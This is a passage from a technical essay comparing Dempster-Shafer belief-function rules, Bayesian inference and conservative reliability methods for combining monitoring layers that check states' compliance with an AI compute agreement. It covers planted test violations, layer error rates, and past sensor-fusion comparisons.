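m(X) = m₁₂(X) + the sum over every Y that contradicts X of [ m₁(X)² m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y)) ]

where m₁₂(X) is the total of the products that agree on X. In the data-centre example, the largest contradictory product is 0.9801. The training run and the missing chips each contributed a weight of 0.99 to it, so each gets half. The product of the training run (0.99) and the power sensor's fault (0.01) is 0.0099, of which the training run gets 99%.

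The table shows the results of applying each rule to the tap and the power sensor. Its last column gives the pignistic probability of a violation of either kind, before any base rate is applied.

| Rule | Training run | Missing chips | Fault | Weight left elsewhere | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 0% |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set | 0% |
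| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on unknown | 67% |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "run or chips", 0.0099 on "run or fault", 0.0099 on "chips or fault" | 99% |
| Murphy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | none | 99% |
| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | none | 99.97% |
| Dempster after 10% discounting | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on unknown | 97% |

Smets's rule gives the clearest warning that something is wrong, because it puts 0.9999 on the empty set. But when a decision is due, Smets rescales the other weights, which makes the fault certain again. Martin concludes that the rule is unsuitable where K is high. The rule does have formal justifications that many others lack, as Pichon and Denœux (2010) point out in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*.

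Yager's 67% comes only from splitting the unknown weight equally among the three answers on the list, two of which are violations. Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same probability as Murphy's average because splitting each contradictory product equally between its two answers gives the average whenever both sources put all their weight on single answers. For such sources, the choice between these two rules affects how the analyst describes the disagreement but not what she decides.

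PCR5 also gives an odd result, because it cuts the weight of a fault to 0.0003 even though both layers gave it 0.01 and it is the only explanation that neither rules out. Yamada's rule produces the same figures for the two doctors, and Daniel calls the effect non-intuitive there. PCR5 nearly removes the one point of agreement, which should also worry anyone who objects that Dempster's rule exaggerates it.

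### What the alternatives cost

Dempster's and Smets's rules give the same result in whatever order the reports arrive. The rules of Yager, Dubois and Prade, and Murphy do not, and neither does PCR5 if the analyst applies it to one report after another.

Under Yager's rule, the result depends on the order in which reports arrive. In the earlier three-layer example, the alarm has a weight of 0.9 and each silence has a weight of 0.5. If both silences arrive before the alarm, the result is 0.225 on violation, 0.075 on compliance and 0.70 on unknown. If the alarm arrives first, the weight on compliance rises to 0.30 and the weight on unknown falls to 0.475. This is because the first silence contradicts the alarm, Yager's rule moves the conflict to unknown, and the second silence then moves half of the weight on unknown to compliance. After applying the base rate, the probability of a violation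 is 1.2% if the alarm arrives last and 0.9% if it arrives first. The same three reports can therefore count slightly for or slightly against a violation, which gives an operator who can delay a report a reason to do so.

For PCR5 the difference in this example is trivial, with a belief in violation of 0.593 or 0.590. Analysts can also avoid the problem entirely by storing the products before dealing with the conflict, as Dezert and Smarandache recommend. They can then combine a new report with the stored products and share out the conflict again. A treaty body that kept full records could do this easily. With Murphy's rule, it would only need to average all the reports at once.

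Another drawback of averaging is that agreement never strengthens a conclusion. When Betty and Sally both reported a fallen limb, Dempster's rule raised the belief from 0.9 to 0.99. Averaging leaves it at 0.9, and would do so even if a hundred independent witnesses said the same thing. Daniel recommends averaging for highly dependent sources, where this is an advantage. If three layers err independently, however, averaging discards most of the benefit of having three.

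For monitoring, the most serious problem concerns the base rate. Under Dempster's rule, an analyst can enter the base rate as one more mass function, and a single alarm with a weight of 0.9 then raises the probability of a violation from 1% to 9.2%. If she does the same with PCR5, the probability jumps to 43%, because the rule treats the base rate as an opinion that conflicts with the alarm and splits the conflicting mass of 0.891 almost equally between "violation" and "no violation". With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probability should be at most 33.6%, even if the layer detects every violation. Yager's rule and averaging produce much the same error. An analyst who uses any of these rules should apply it to the layers alone and then bring in the base rate through Bayes' rule.

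Dempster's and Smets's rules have the opposite weakness, since they can stop responding to evidence. In an example from Dezert and Smarandache, one source divides its weight between answers A and C, another between A and B, and a third between B and C. The first two together leave only A, which the third rules out. Dempster's rule then divides zero by zero, while Smets's rule puts all the weight on the empty set, where it stays whatever a fourth source reports. PCR5 still responds to a fourth source. But the first three sources have together ruled out every answer, so an analyst who gets that result should investigate them before asking for a fourth.

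Martin warns that K does not measure disagreement, because identical reports also produce it. This is a problem if she wants to use K to decide when to investigate. If two layers each divide their weight equally among three explanations, they agree exactly, yet K is 0.67. In the three-layer example, the alarm and one silence produce a K of only 0.45. K also tends to rise as sources are added, so a monitoring system with many layers would be more likely to exceed a fixed limit.

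Martin would instead measure how far each source's mass function is from the others and discount the sources that differ most. This is useful when most sources are sound, but dangerous when several layers share a blind spot. With one of the measures he describes, an average distance, the alarm in the three-layer example keeps 69% of its weight and each silence keeps 93%, because the silences agree with each other. With the base rate included, the probability of a violation falls from 2.5% to 0.7%. The only layer that reported anything is discounted most because it is outnumbered, although two blind layers would also have agreed with each other.

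Smarandache and Dezert describe a general formula that lets an analyst divide K among the sets of answers in any proportions. Each choice of proportions is another rule, so there are infinitely many, and an accused state that disliked one result could always find a rule that gave a better one. Pichon, Destercke and Burger consider combining sources whose behaviour is largely unknown an open problem, and favour an approach that makes the assumptions about the sources clear. It seems right to ask the same of a monitoring agreement. Dubois and Prade's rule, for example, assumes that at least one of two conflicting layers is right. Governments could debate that assumption before any layer reports, but being told only that an analyst used PCR5 would give them no assumption to debate.

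### A second source that changes nothing

Supporters of Dempster's rule sometimes advise against using it when K is high. Dezert and the computer scientist Albena Tchamova devised an example in which that advice doesn't help. Aragão and Alcântara (2024), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, set it out for two equally trusted doctors. In monitoring terms, the answers are a secret training run, missing chips and compliance, and the layers report as follows:

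| | First layer | Second layer | Combined by Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | a | 0 | a |
| Training run or missing chips | 1 − a | b₁ | 1 − a |
| Compliance | 0 | 1 − b₁ − b₂ | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | b₂ | 0 |

The combined result is the first layer's report, unchanged. Suppose a is 0.7 and the second layer puts 0.9 on compliance, with b₁ and b₂ at 0.05 each. The weight on compliance contradicts everything in the first layer's report, so K is 0.9 and the rule discards that weight. The rest of the second layer's report doesn't distinguish between a training run and missing chips, so it multiplies both of the first layer's weights by b₁ + b₂, or 0.1, and rescaling restores them to their original values. If the second layer had put only 0.1 on compliance, K would have been 0.1 and the result would have been the same.

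Tchamova and Dezert (2012) call this the rule's "dictatorial power". *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory* uses a similar example and concludes that the theory suits only certain kinds of situation, which nobody has yet clearly identified.

The first layer determines the result because it assigns no mass to compliance or to unknown. This makes a violation certain and leaves only its kind open. No evidence could change the mind of a Bayesian who was certain of a violation either. The example is still a better criticism than Zadeh's. Anyone would notice that combining the opinions of two doctors who both doubt a tumour makes a tumour certain, but here neither the result nor a low K would show an analyst that she had ignored a layer.

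The solution is again to discount the source. If the analyst discounts the first layer by 1%, the second layer's 0.9 on compliance raises the combined belief in compliance from zero to 0.08. At a discount of 10%, it rises to 0.47. This steep change shows how much the original result depended on assuming that the first layer was infallible, which cannot be justified for any untested layer. It also means that the analyst has to defend her choice of discount rate, whereas in Zadeh's example almost any rate would work.

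### Two statistics about the same incidents

Brodzik and Enders offer a different kind of counterexample, in which the contradiction is mild and the sources are correct. One source puts 1/4 on answer a and 3/4 on "b or c". The other puts 1/2 on "a or b" and 1/2 on c. Brodzik and Enders treat both as partial information about one fixed probability distribution, which must then give a 1/4, b 1/4 and c 1/2. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting mass, K = 1/8, and gives a 1/7, b 3/7 and c 3/7.

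They then make the first source vaguer by moving 1/4 from "b or c" to unknown. Dempster's rule now gives b a belief of 2/7 and a plausibility of 3/7, but the true probability of b must lie between 0 and 1/4, so the two ranges don't overlap. Brodzik and Enders show that in examples of this form the rule agrees with the probabilities only when K is zero.

The arithmetic is right, but Dempster's rule was never meant for this task. Suppose an agreement's secretariat has a list of past breaches. One office finds that a quarter were secret training runs, and another finds that half were removals of chips. By subtraction, the remaining quarter were something else. The two offices' figures describe the same list and are fully consistent, even though K is not zero. Dempster's rule requires independent evidence about a single uncertain case, which the offices have not supplied.

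Brodzik and Enders conclude that it is generally inappropriate to interpret the results of Dempster's rule as probabilities. Shafer would agree, so the example is mainly a warning to users. Monitoring data will often include both statistics about past cases and reports about the present one. If an analyst puts both into a mass function, the software will combine them without reporting a problem.

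### Whether Dempster's rule generalises Bayes' rule

Shafer's 1976 book presents Bayesian theory as a special case of his own. *Why Dempster's Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* disputes this and finds that the two rules are compatible only when the sources supply ordinary probabilities and the prior is uniform or expresses no information.

The two sides have different operations in mind. Suppose two layers with mean detection rates of 50% both raise alarms. Each alarm alone gives a 20% probability of violation, and Bayes' rule gives 86% for the two together. An analyst who feeds the two 20% figures into Dempster's rule gets 6%, because both figures already include the base rate, which is then counted twice. In this use, Dempster's rule does not generalise Bayes' rule.

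She could instead enter the base rate once, as its own mass function, and represent each alarm by 0.96 on violation and 0.04 on unknown, which matches its likelihood ratio of 25. The result is then 86%, the same as under Bayes' rule. Shafer's claim holds when one input is a prior and the others represent the evidence alone, but it fails when the inputs are opinions that already include a prior, as doctors' diagnoses and intelligence assessments usually do. Before combining reports from several agencies, a government would therefore need to know whether each agency had already allowed for how rarely states cheat.

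### The Z-box

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han try to settle the dispute with an electronic circuit. A 6-volt battery feeds two branches, which share three light-emitting diodes, A, B and C. The first branch alone sends 32.5 milliamps through A, none through B and 3.6 through C. These are 0.9, 0 and 0.1 of the total current, which match a common version of the first doctor's weights. The second branch alone sends none through A, 32.5 through B and 3.6 through C, which matches the second doctor's weights.

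With both branches switched on, the currents are 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamps, or shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Dempster's rule predicts shares of 0, 0 and 1. Dezert and colleagues conclude that nature supports Zadeh, and that the rule can't predict the result of a physical fusion process.

Dezert and colleagues call the experiment real, but the currents with both branches on come from circuit-simulation software. That matters little, because two currents that flow into the same diode undoubtedly add up. They observe that the result matches simple averaging, but a circuit built to add currents could hardly have produced a different result.

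Other equipment would give the opposite result. Suppose one coloured filter passes 90% of red light, no green and 10% of blue, and another passes no red, 90% of green and 10% of blue. When white light shines through both, the first filter blocks the green, the second blocks the red, and only blue light comes out, at 1% of its original strength. The fractions passed by the two filters multiply, as the sources' weights do in Dempster's rule, so this experiment appears to support the rule's conclusion that the patient certainly has a tumour.

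Neither device can refute a rule of reasoning, because neither contains anything to reason about. The doctors disagree about which condition the patient already has, whereas the branches of the circuit drive currents, and switching on the second branch changes how brightly the diodes glow. The shares aren't degrees of belief either. Dezert and colleagues say the question is which diode shines most strongly, but with only the first branch on, the answer is A with certainty, not with a probability of 0.9. They add that the meaning of the numbers is not their main concern. It has to be, because the same numbers should be multiplied if they are likelihoods from independent sources, but combined by something closer to averaging if they are two readings of the same evidence.

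A researcher could test a combination rule by collecting many cases with known answers in which the sources gave a particular pair of reports, then counting how often each answer was true. The imaginary hospital is a test of this kind, as was Dezert's simulation of two classifiers. Averaging would fail in the hospital because it gives a tumour a 1% chance, when every patient with both reports has one. If the doctors sometimes confused meningitis with concussion, the count would show that the original zeros were wrong, and a rule that treated them as exact would fail instead. For monitoring layers, such a test would require a supply of real or convincingly staged violations.

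## What can be learned about a layer that has never met a violator

Staged violations are scarce and real ones are hidden, so most of a layer's record would come from sites that the parties presume compliant. The probability of such a record depends on the false-alarm rate f, not on the detection rate d. Applying Bayes' rule to it therefore leaves an analyst's prior for d unchanged, even after 20,000 reviews. Statisticians say that the data do not *identify* d. Using a set of priors does not solve the problem, because each prior in the set is also left unchanged.

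The record can change her view of d only if her prior links d to f. Suppose she thinks the layer is equally likely to be sensitive (d = 90%, f = 4%) or insensitive (d = 30%, f = 1%). Four alarms in 200 reviews fit the insensitive layer better, so her mean for d falls from 60% to 53%. But the change depends on her assumption that sensitive layers raise more false alarms, which she can't check from a record with no violators.

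The estimate of f, in turn, depends on the assumption that the sites complied. When a share v of the reviews are of violating sites, the layer's overall alarm rate is

vd + (1 − v)f

Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, give the same formula for medical tests and point out that it has three unknowns, but the data supply only one number. An alarm rate of 2% could even occur with f at zero, if 4% of the sites were cheating and the layer caught half of them. In the earlier case, where 1% of the reviews were of violating sites and the layer caught them all, f was about 1%. If f is also about 1% for the layer that has now raised the alarm, the top of the three-layer range is 51% instead of 34.5%.

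### Agreement between layers

An analyst might hope to learn more by comparing the layers with one another. Doctors face a similar problem when they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no certain way to tell who is ill. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that the tests' error rates can sometimes still be estimated.

Their method relies on the fact that independent errors don't coincide more often than chance predicts. If two layers err independently, their alarms can be correlated only because some sites are in violation and others are not:

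P(both alarm) − P(first alarms) × P(second alarms) = v(1 − v)(d₁ − f₁)(d₂ − f₂)

This equation alone has too many unknowns, so Hui and Walter apply both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each person has one of four possible pairs of results, which gives three independent frequencies per population and six in total. There are also six unknowns: two disease rates, two false-positive rates and two false-negative rates.

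The method was tried on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. It estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these rates, although the proven cases came from the same sanatorium study.

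A treaty body would have no equivalent of the sanatorium. If every site complies, v is zero, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero and d disappears. If the two groups of sites have the same violation rate, infinitely many combinations of error rates fit the data equally well. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can also perform very poorly when the rates are similar. With violation rates of 0.5% and 2%, 200 reviews of each group would produce about five violations in total, too few for a precise estimate of d even if the analyst knew which reviews involved violations.

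There is also a mirror-image solution, which swaps violation with compliance and each layer's errors with its correct reports. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the standard test has some practical value. The equivalent assumption for a layer is that d exceeds f, but a skilful operator might be able to make that false.

With three independent layers, a single population can be enough. The eight possible patterns of reports give seven independent frequencies, and there are seven unknowns. But having as many frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer, as Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) emphasise in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*. The design also leaves no spare data to check whether the layers err independently. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for this three-test case and concludes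 that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

Suppose, for example, that every site in a group complies. In 2% of reviews, maintenance work disturbs the equipment, and each layer then has a 90% chance of a false alarm. In the other reviews the chance is 0.2%. The method would fit these data perfectly with estimates that 2% of the reviews were of violators and that every layer detects 90% of violations. It would correctly separate two kinds of review, but the data don't show whether maintenance or cheating causes the difference.

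Shared blind spots cause the opposite error. If half of all violators use a disguise that makes them look compliant to every layer, the method will count those violators as compliant and estimate d from the other half alone. It might then report 90% when the true average is 46%. Both errors would make the layers look better than they are.

### Weights learned from past performance

Recent methods for combining belief functions try to learn from each source's past performance how much to trust it. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method that groups past cases by similar context and weights the sources separately in each group. It looks for cases in which Dempster's rule gave the wrong answer. In those cases, the source whose report was closest to the truth gains credit,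 and a source that was wrong loses credit according to how much the combined result changes without it. The totals determine each source's weight in new cases of the same kind.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 16 standard datasets, with decision trees as the sources. It ranked first on average against eight other methods based on belief functions and three strong machine-learning methods. Removing the historical weights reduced one of the main accuracy measures by about 5%, more than removing any other component did.

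Those datasets include the correct answer for every past case, and the method can't assign credit without it. A treaty body could supply only the presumed answer, "compliance", so a layer would lose credit for alarms but never for missed violations, as with learned discount rates. If a site had in fact been cheating, a layer would lose credit for correctly raising an alarm there. So this method, too, needs labelled violations from each context where the weights will be used.

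### Planted violations

The parties could create labelled violations by agreeing that someone will run forbidden work at a monitored site and record whether each layer raises an alarm. Suppose a layer catches all n of the violations planted in this way. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior has a posterior proportional to dⁿ, and its mean is

∫ dⁿ⁺¹ dd / ∫ dⁿ dd = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The posterior mean is also the probability that the layer will catch the next violation of the same kind. The uniform prior affects the mean as if one catch and one miss had been added to the record.

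In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley considers how to predict the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. He objects that standard Bayesian answers depend on how the possible outcomes are listed, as pignistic probabilities do.

Walley's solution is a set of priors. In the version used here, the set contains every beta prior whose imaginary catches and misses add up to two. Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) call it "almost vacuous" because it allows every mean between 0 and 1 before any data are collected. After n catches in n tests, the most sceptical prior adds two misses and the most favourable adds two catches, so the mean lies between n/(n + 2) and 1. In a worked example by Lee, the same method puts the probability that the next marble is red between 1/8 and 3/8 after one red in six draws. The total of two is a convention,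 and using one instead would raise the lower limit after ten catches in ten tests from 83% to 91%.

Dempster's method uses no prior for d. Martin, Zhang and Liu (2010), in *Dempster-Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs*, explain how it works for a series of yes-or-no results. In monitoring terms, each planted violation has a hidden difficulty, drawn at random from between 0 and 1, and the layer catches it if the difficulty is no greater than d. If the layer catches all n, then d must be at least as large as the greatest of the n difficulties, but nothing more follows. The evidence therefore puts d somewhere between that unknown maximum and 1. The belief that d is at least b is the probability that the maximum is at least b, which is 1 − bⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

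b = 0.05^(1/n)

Classical statistics gives the same bound by a different argument. If d were below b, the chance of catching all n violations would be less than bⁿ, or 5%. Martin and colleagues note that Dempster's beliefs don't generally come with guaranteed long-run error rates, so this agreement is useful here but shouldn't be expected in other problems. A related review, *Inferential Models* (2026), argues that when no real prior exists, an analyst should not insert a default one and then treat the result as objective. For an untested layer, this favors the third column of figures below over the first.

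| Planted violations, all of which the layer caught | Mean of d, uniform prior | Walley's range for the mean | Dempster's 95% lower bound on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 to 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 91.7% | 83.3% to 100% | 74.1% |
| 30 | 96.9% | 93.8% to 100% | 90.5% |

The last column is lower because a bound is more cautious than a mean. The bound is a value that d probably exceeds, whereas a mean is the chance of catching the next planted violation. The most sceptical prior in Walley's set would give a 95% bound of 64% after ten tests, which is lower than Dempster's.

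Even ten tests would settle the three-layer example. With no alarms except the first layer's, the probability of a violation is highest when the first layer catches everything and the silent layers are as poor as the evidence permits. If d is at least 74.1% for each layer, then

L ≤ 1 × 0.259 × 0.259 = 0.067

and the probability of a violation is at most 3.4%, below the 5% threshold.

| Planted violations per layer, all caught | Probability of violation, uniform priors | Highest, Walley's priors | Highest, d at or above Dempster's bound |
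|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Under all three methods, an inspection is justified before the tests (if the government uses the worst-case rule for the ranges) but not after them. Eight planted violations per layer would have been enough to change the decision. The result is fragile, though, because if each layer had missed one of its ten planted violations, the bound would have fallen to 61% and the highest probability would have been 7.6%.

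Two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence may not both hold with 95% confidence. Only the two silent layers' bounds matter here, so the analyst can restore 95% joint confidence by raising the confidence in each to 97.5%. The bounds then fall to 69% and the highest probability becomes 4.8%, still just under the threshold.

The assumption that the layers miss violations independently matters more. An analyst can avoid it by exposing all the layers to the same planted violations and counting how often the second and third both miss one. If that never happens in ten tests, the probability that both miss a violation is at most 25.9%, and the highest probability of a violation is 12%. Bringing the latter below 5% would take 29 joint tests without a double miss. Planting violations for one layer at a time is therefore a poor way to save effort if the parties suspect that the layers share a weakness.

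### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a similar problem, since a reactor's protection system may pass every test and still have an unknown failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor seldom has grounds for a complete prior. Choosing a convenient one adds assumptions that can dominate the answer when there are few or no failures. The assessor may still be able to defend a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

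*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only that statement. Infinitely many priors agree with it, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. For a monitoring layer, let θ be the engineers' confidence, before any tests, that d is at least g. The analyst wants to claim that d is at least some lower value b. The least favourable prior puts the weight θ exactly at g, the poorest layer that meets the engineers' expectation. It puts the rest just below b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After n catches in n tests, her confidence in the claim is therefore at least

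θgⁿ / [θgⁿ + (1 − θ)bⁿ]

Suppose a good layer catches 95% of test violations and a bad one catches 74%. Ten catches in ten tests then raise the probability that the layer is good from 50% to 92%, from 90% to 99%, or from 10% to 57%, depending on the prior θ. If θ is zero, the result stays zero however many tests the layer passes, so the method can't start from complete ignorance. The parties would have to agree on at least one modest claim about the layer's design.

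Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use the same approach to bound the probability that a system will work next time. If the engineers are 50% confident that d is at least 95%, the worst-case chance that the layer catches the next planted violation is 47.5% before testing and 92.5% after ten catches. Further catches raise this towards 95% but never above it, because the engineers' statement allows d to be exactly 95%.

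The prior that produces the 92.5% puts half its weight on a detection rate of 95% and half on about 84%. Nobody would believe such a prior, and Salako and Muhammad say it represents a cautious reading of the evidence, not the assessor's beliefs. They also distinguish their aim from that of robust Bayesians, who compare both ends of a range to see how much the prior matters. A conservative assessor calculates only the worse end and checks whether it is acceptable.

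Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior can be conservative for one conclusion and not for another. In the three-layer example, a low detection rate is the pessimistic assumption for a silent layer but not for the one that raised the alarm. An analyst who assumed the lowest supportable rate for every layer would understate the highest probability of a violation, so she has to look for the worst case of the combined judgment rather than of each layer separately.

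All these calculations assume that the planted violations are independent tests. Ten runs of the same forbidden program, disguised in the same way, may provide no more evidence than one run. In that case, the 95% bound on d would be 5% instead of 74%, and the highest probability of a violation would be 32%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a long enough run of successes can reduce a conservative assessor's confidence. Suppose that a layer is equally likely to be good or poor. A good layer catches 95% of violations, and its tests are independent. A poor layer has a 50% chance of catching the first planted violation, and every later test repeats that result. The probability that the layer is good rises to 66% after one catch, but falls to 54% after ten and 30% after thirty. Even a good layer would probably have missed at least one of thirty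 violations, so an unbroken record is evidence that the tests are just repeating the first result.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a more reassuring case, in which an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent ends up nearly as confident as one who assumes they are. The discouraging result arises when the evidence before testing is weak, as it usually is for an untested layer. The practical remedy is to vary the planted violations as much as possible.

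### From planted tests to a real violator

A detection rate measured on planted violations applies to violations like them. Lewis and Torgerson make the same point about medical tests, whose accuracy depends on the population tested. They distinguish accuracy on laboratory samples from accuracy on people drawn from the population of interest, and advise considerable caution about manufacturers' figures. Baker and colleagues require verification to work even against states determined to conceal what they are doing. Unlike a disease, such a state would look for whatever the tests had missed.

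If a layer always detects 19 of 20 possible ways of cheating and never detects the other one, testers who choose a method at random each time have a 60% chance of seeing it catch ten violations out of ten. They would need 59 tests to have a 95% chance of finding the gap. The 74% bound holds for an opponent who also picks a method at random, but a state that has studied the layer will use the one method that works, so the detection rate it faces is zero.

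An analyst can include this doubt explicitly. Let q be the probability that a real violator would cheat in a way that the planted tests represent. If it would not, she assumes the worst, which is that the first layer raises an alarm and the other two are silent. After ten catches in ten tests for each layer,

L ≤ q × 0.067 + (1 − q)

The probability of a violation stays below 5% only if L is below 0.10, so q must exceed 96%. Even if unlimited tests reduced the 0.067 to zero, q would still have to exceed 90%. After a few dozen planted violations, the parties would therefore gain little from planting more of the same kind and much more from evidence about how a state would actually cheat.

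Zhao and colleagues study a related problem, in which a self-driving car moves to different roads after testing. They extend conservative inference to two failure rates, one before the change and one after, and use any relationship between them that the assessor can defend. If the new roads are less demanding, for example, the old record can support a claim about the new conditions. A real violator is a more demanding test than a planted one, so the analyst would need a limit on how far d could fall. The 2026 experiments give some idea of the size of the drop, since new disguises cut detection by half or more in the worst cases, but researchers designed those disguises and a state might design more effective ones.

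Who plants the violations also matters, because silence from layers with a good test record helps clear an accused state. A state that ran its own tests would therefore have a reason to make them easy, while its accusers would have a reason to make them hard. The test plan should belong to a team that neither side controls and that gains from defeating the layers. Amodo describes a similar, government-funded red team at Lucid's testbed. Publishing the team's successes would make the test record more credible, but it would also show violators which disguises work until someone fixes the layer.

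Such a team can protect the result against a state that chooses among known disguises by testing each disguise separately, rather than mixing them in one series, and reporting the lowest bound. If a layer catches all ten violations planted under each of five disguises, the analyst can be 95% confident that d is at least 63% for all five at once. Catching all thirteen of thirteen under each would raise this to 70%. The bound holds whichever of the five the state chooses, but it gives no assurance about any other disguise.

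## How the methods have performed in comparisons and in treaty monitoring

Military researchers can create cases with known answers by simulating an aircraft or missile whose identity they have chosen. Several have run both belief functions and Bayesian methods on the same task.

### Aircraft and missiles

The early dispute was about sensors that report at different levels of detail. One sensor might identify an aircraft's type, another only that it is a fighter, and a third only that it is hostile. Bogler (1987), in *Shafer-dempster reasoning with applications to multisensor target identification systems*, accepted that Bayes' rule is provably optimal when all sensors report at a single level. He argued that they often don't, and offered belief functions as a way to combine reports at different levels. Buede (1988), in *Shafer-Dempster and Bayesian reasoning*, disputed the claim that Bayesian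 methods require all sensors to report at one level. A Bayesian needs only the probability of each report for each type of aircraft, so a report of "fighter" supports every type of fighter and counts against every type of transport. The same approach works for a monitoring layer that can detect a violation but not its kind.

Buede and Girardi (1997), in *A target identification comparison of Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer multisensor fusion*, ran both methods on a broad range of aircraft-identification scenarios. Some reports were missing and others belonged to a different aircraft. The Bayesian method handled these problems and reached an answer much faster than Dempster–Shafer. VisionBib's bibliography *ATR -- Multiple Sensors, Multiple Algorithms, Fusion* lists a July 2000 correction to the article, so the article's figures are best read alongside it.

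Buede and Girardi scored each method by how long it took to approach its own long-run value. That makes sense for a pilot with seconds to decide, but a method can settle quickly on a wrong answer, as the generalized Bayesian theorem did with 2 alarms in 100 reviews. For an inspectorate that reviews a site once a month, whether the final value is right matters much more than how quickly the method reaches it.

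A project at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which aimed to help navy ships identify targets, counted correct answers instead. Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, describes a simulation with four possible targets. Each target operates in one of two equally likely modes, and the sensor reads a value, such as a radio frequency, that could often have come from more than one target. The simulated readings were either spread evenly over each target's range or bunched around the middle. The researchers tuned each classifier to expect one pattern or the other, which gave two combinations in which its expectations were right and two in which they were wrong. After five readings, the results over the four combinations were:

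| | Bayesian | Belief functions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of a correct answer | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Spread | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The Bayesian classifier generally performed better, but it did worse than the Dempster–Shafer classifier when its model assumed bunched readings and the real ones were evenly spread. Under that assumption, a reading near the edge of the range is almost impossible, so the classifier can rule out the true target. Engineers could make the same mistake when modeling a monitoring layer if they imagine too narrow a range of violations. The Bayesian classifier's performance also varied more, which suggests that the Bayesian method gains more from a correct model and loses more from an incorrect one.

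That conclusion does not hold for a different way of assigning the masses, which Peri also reports. With those masses, the two methods did equally well on average when readings were evenly spread and both classifiers expected this. When the readings were bunched instead, belief functions did slightly better. The 12-point gap in the first test therefore reflects how the researchers assigned the masses as well as which theory they used.

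Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006), in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, found that this choice can put the belief-function result above or below the Bayesian one. The task was to distinguish a missile's warhead from its booster and its steering module. Two sensors measured two features of each object at twelve successive moments, and the researchers averaged the results of 1,000 simulated runs. Both methods used the same known probabilities for every reading.

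Maurer and colleagues describe three ways to turn those probabilities into masses. To illustrate them, suppose that five independent readings of the same object each give, with equal base rates, a probability of 0.5 for the warhead, 0.3 for the booster and 0.2 for the steering module.

| How the analyst assigns the masses | Mass on warhead | Mass on "warhead or booster" | Mass on unknown | Probability of warhead after five readings |
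|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each object gets its own probability | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Each set gets the difference between successive probabilities | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 67% |
| The warhead keeps its probability and the two larger sets share the rest | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 97% |

The first row is the same as Bayes' rule. When the sensors distinguished the objects only weakly, the simulation showed the same pattern as the other two rows, with the second assignment settling below the Bayesian probability and the third above it. Maurer and colleagues call the third more satisfactory, partly because it settled faster. But they had designed the scenario to suit a Bayesian approach perfectly, so the Bayesian probability should have been correct, and the third assignment's higher figure meant more confidence than the readings justified.

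Peri credits J. K. Haspert with observing that the ratio of plausibilities equals the ratio of likelihoods, which would remove the discrepancy. To satisfy this in the example, the analyst would assign masses of 0.4 to the warhead, 0.2 to "warhead or booster" and 0.4 to unknown. Dempster's rule then gives 92%, as Bayes' rule does. The disagreement in the table therefore comes from translating the same probabilities into masses in different ways, and is not evidence that either theory is better.

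### Sensors of uncertain quality

Peri and Maurer et al. knew how their sensors behaved because that was part of the simulation. Supporters of belief functions recommend them mainly for cases where nobody knows this. El-Mahassni, Davey and Legg (2010) came closer to that situation in *Analysis and Comparison of Probability Transformations for Fusing Sensors*, which studied sensors with uncertain detection performance under the transferable belief model. If the prior probability of a target is also uncertain, some weight stays on "unknown" after the sensors have reported. El-Mahassni and colleagues analysed several ways to turn the result into a probability and compared them with Bayesian results in which the prior was itself random.

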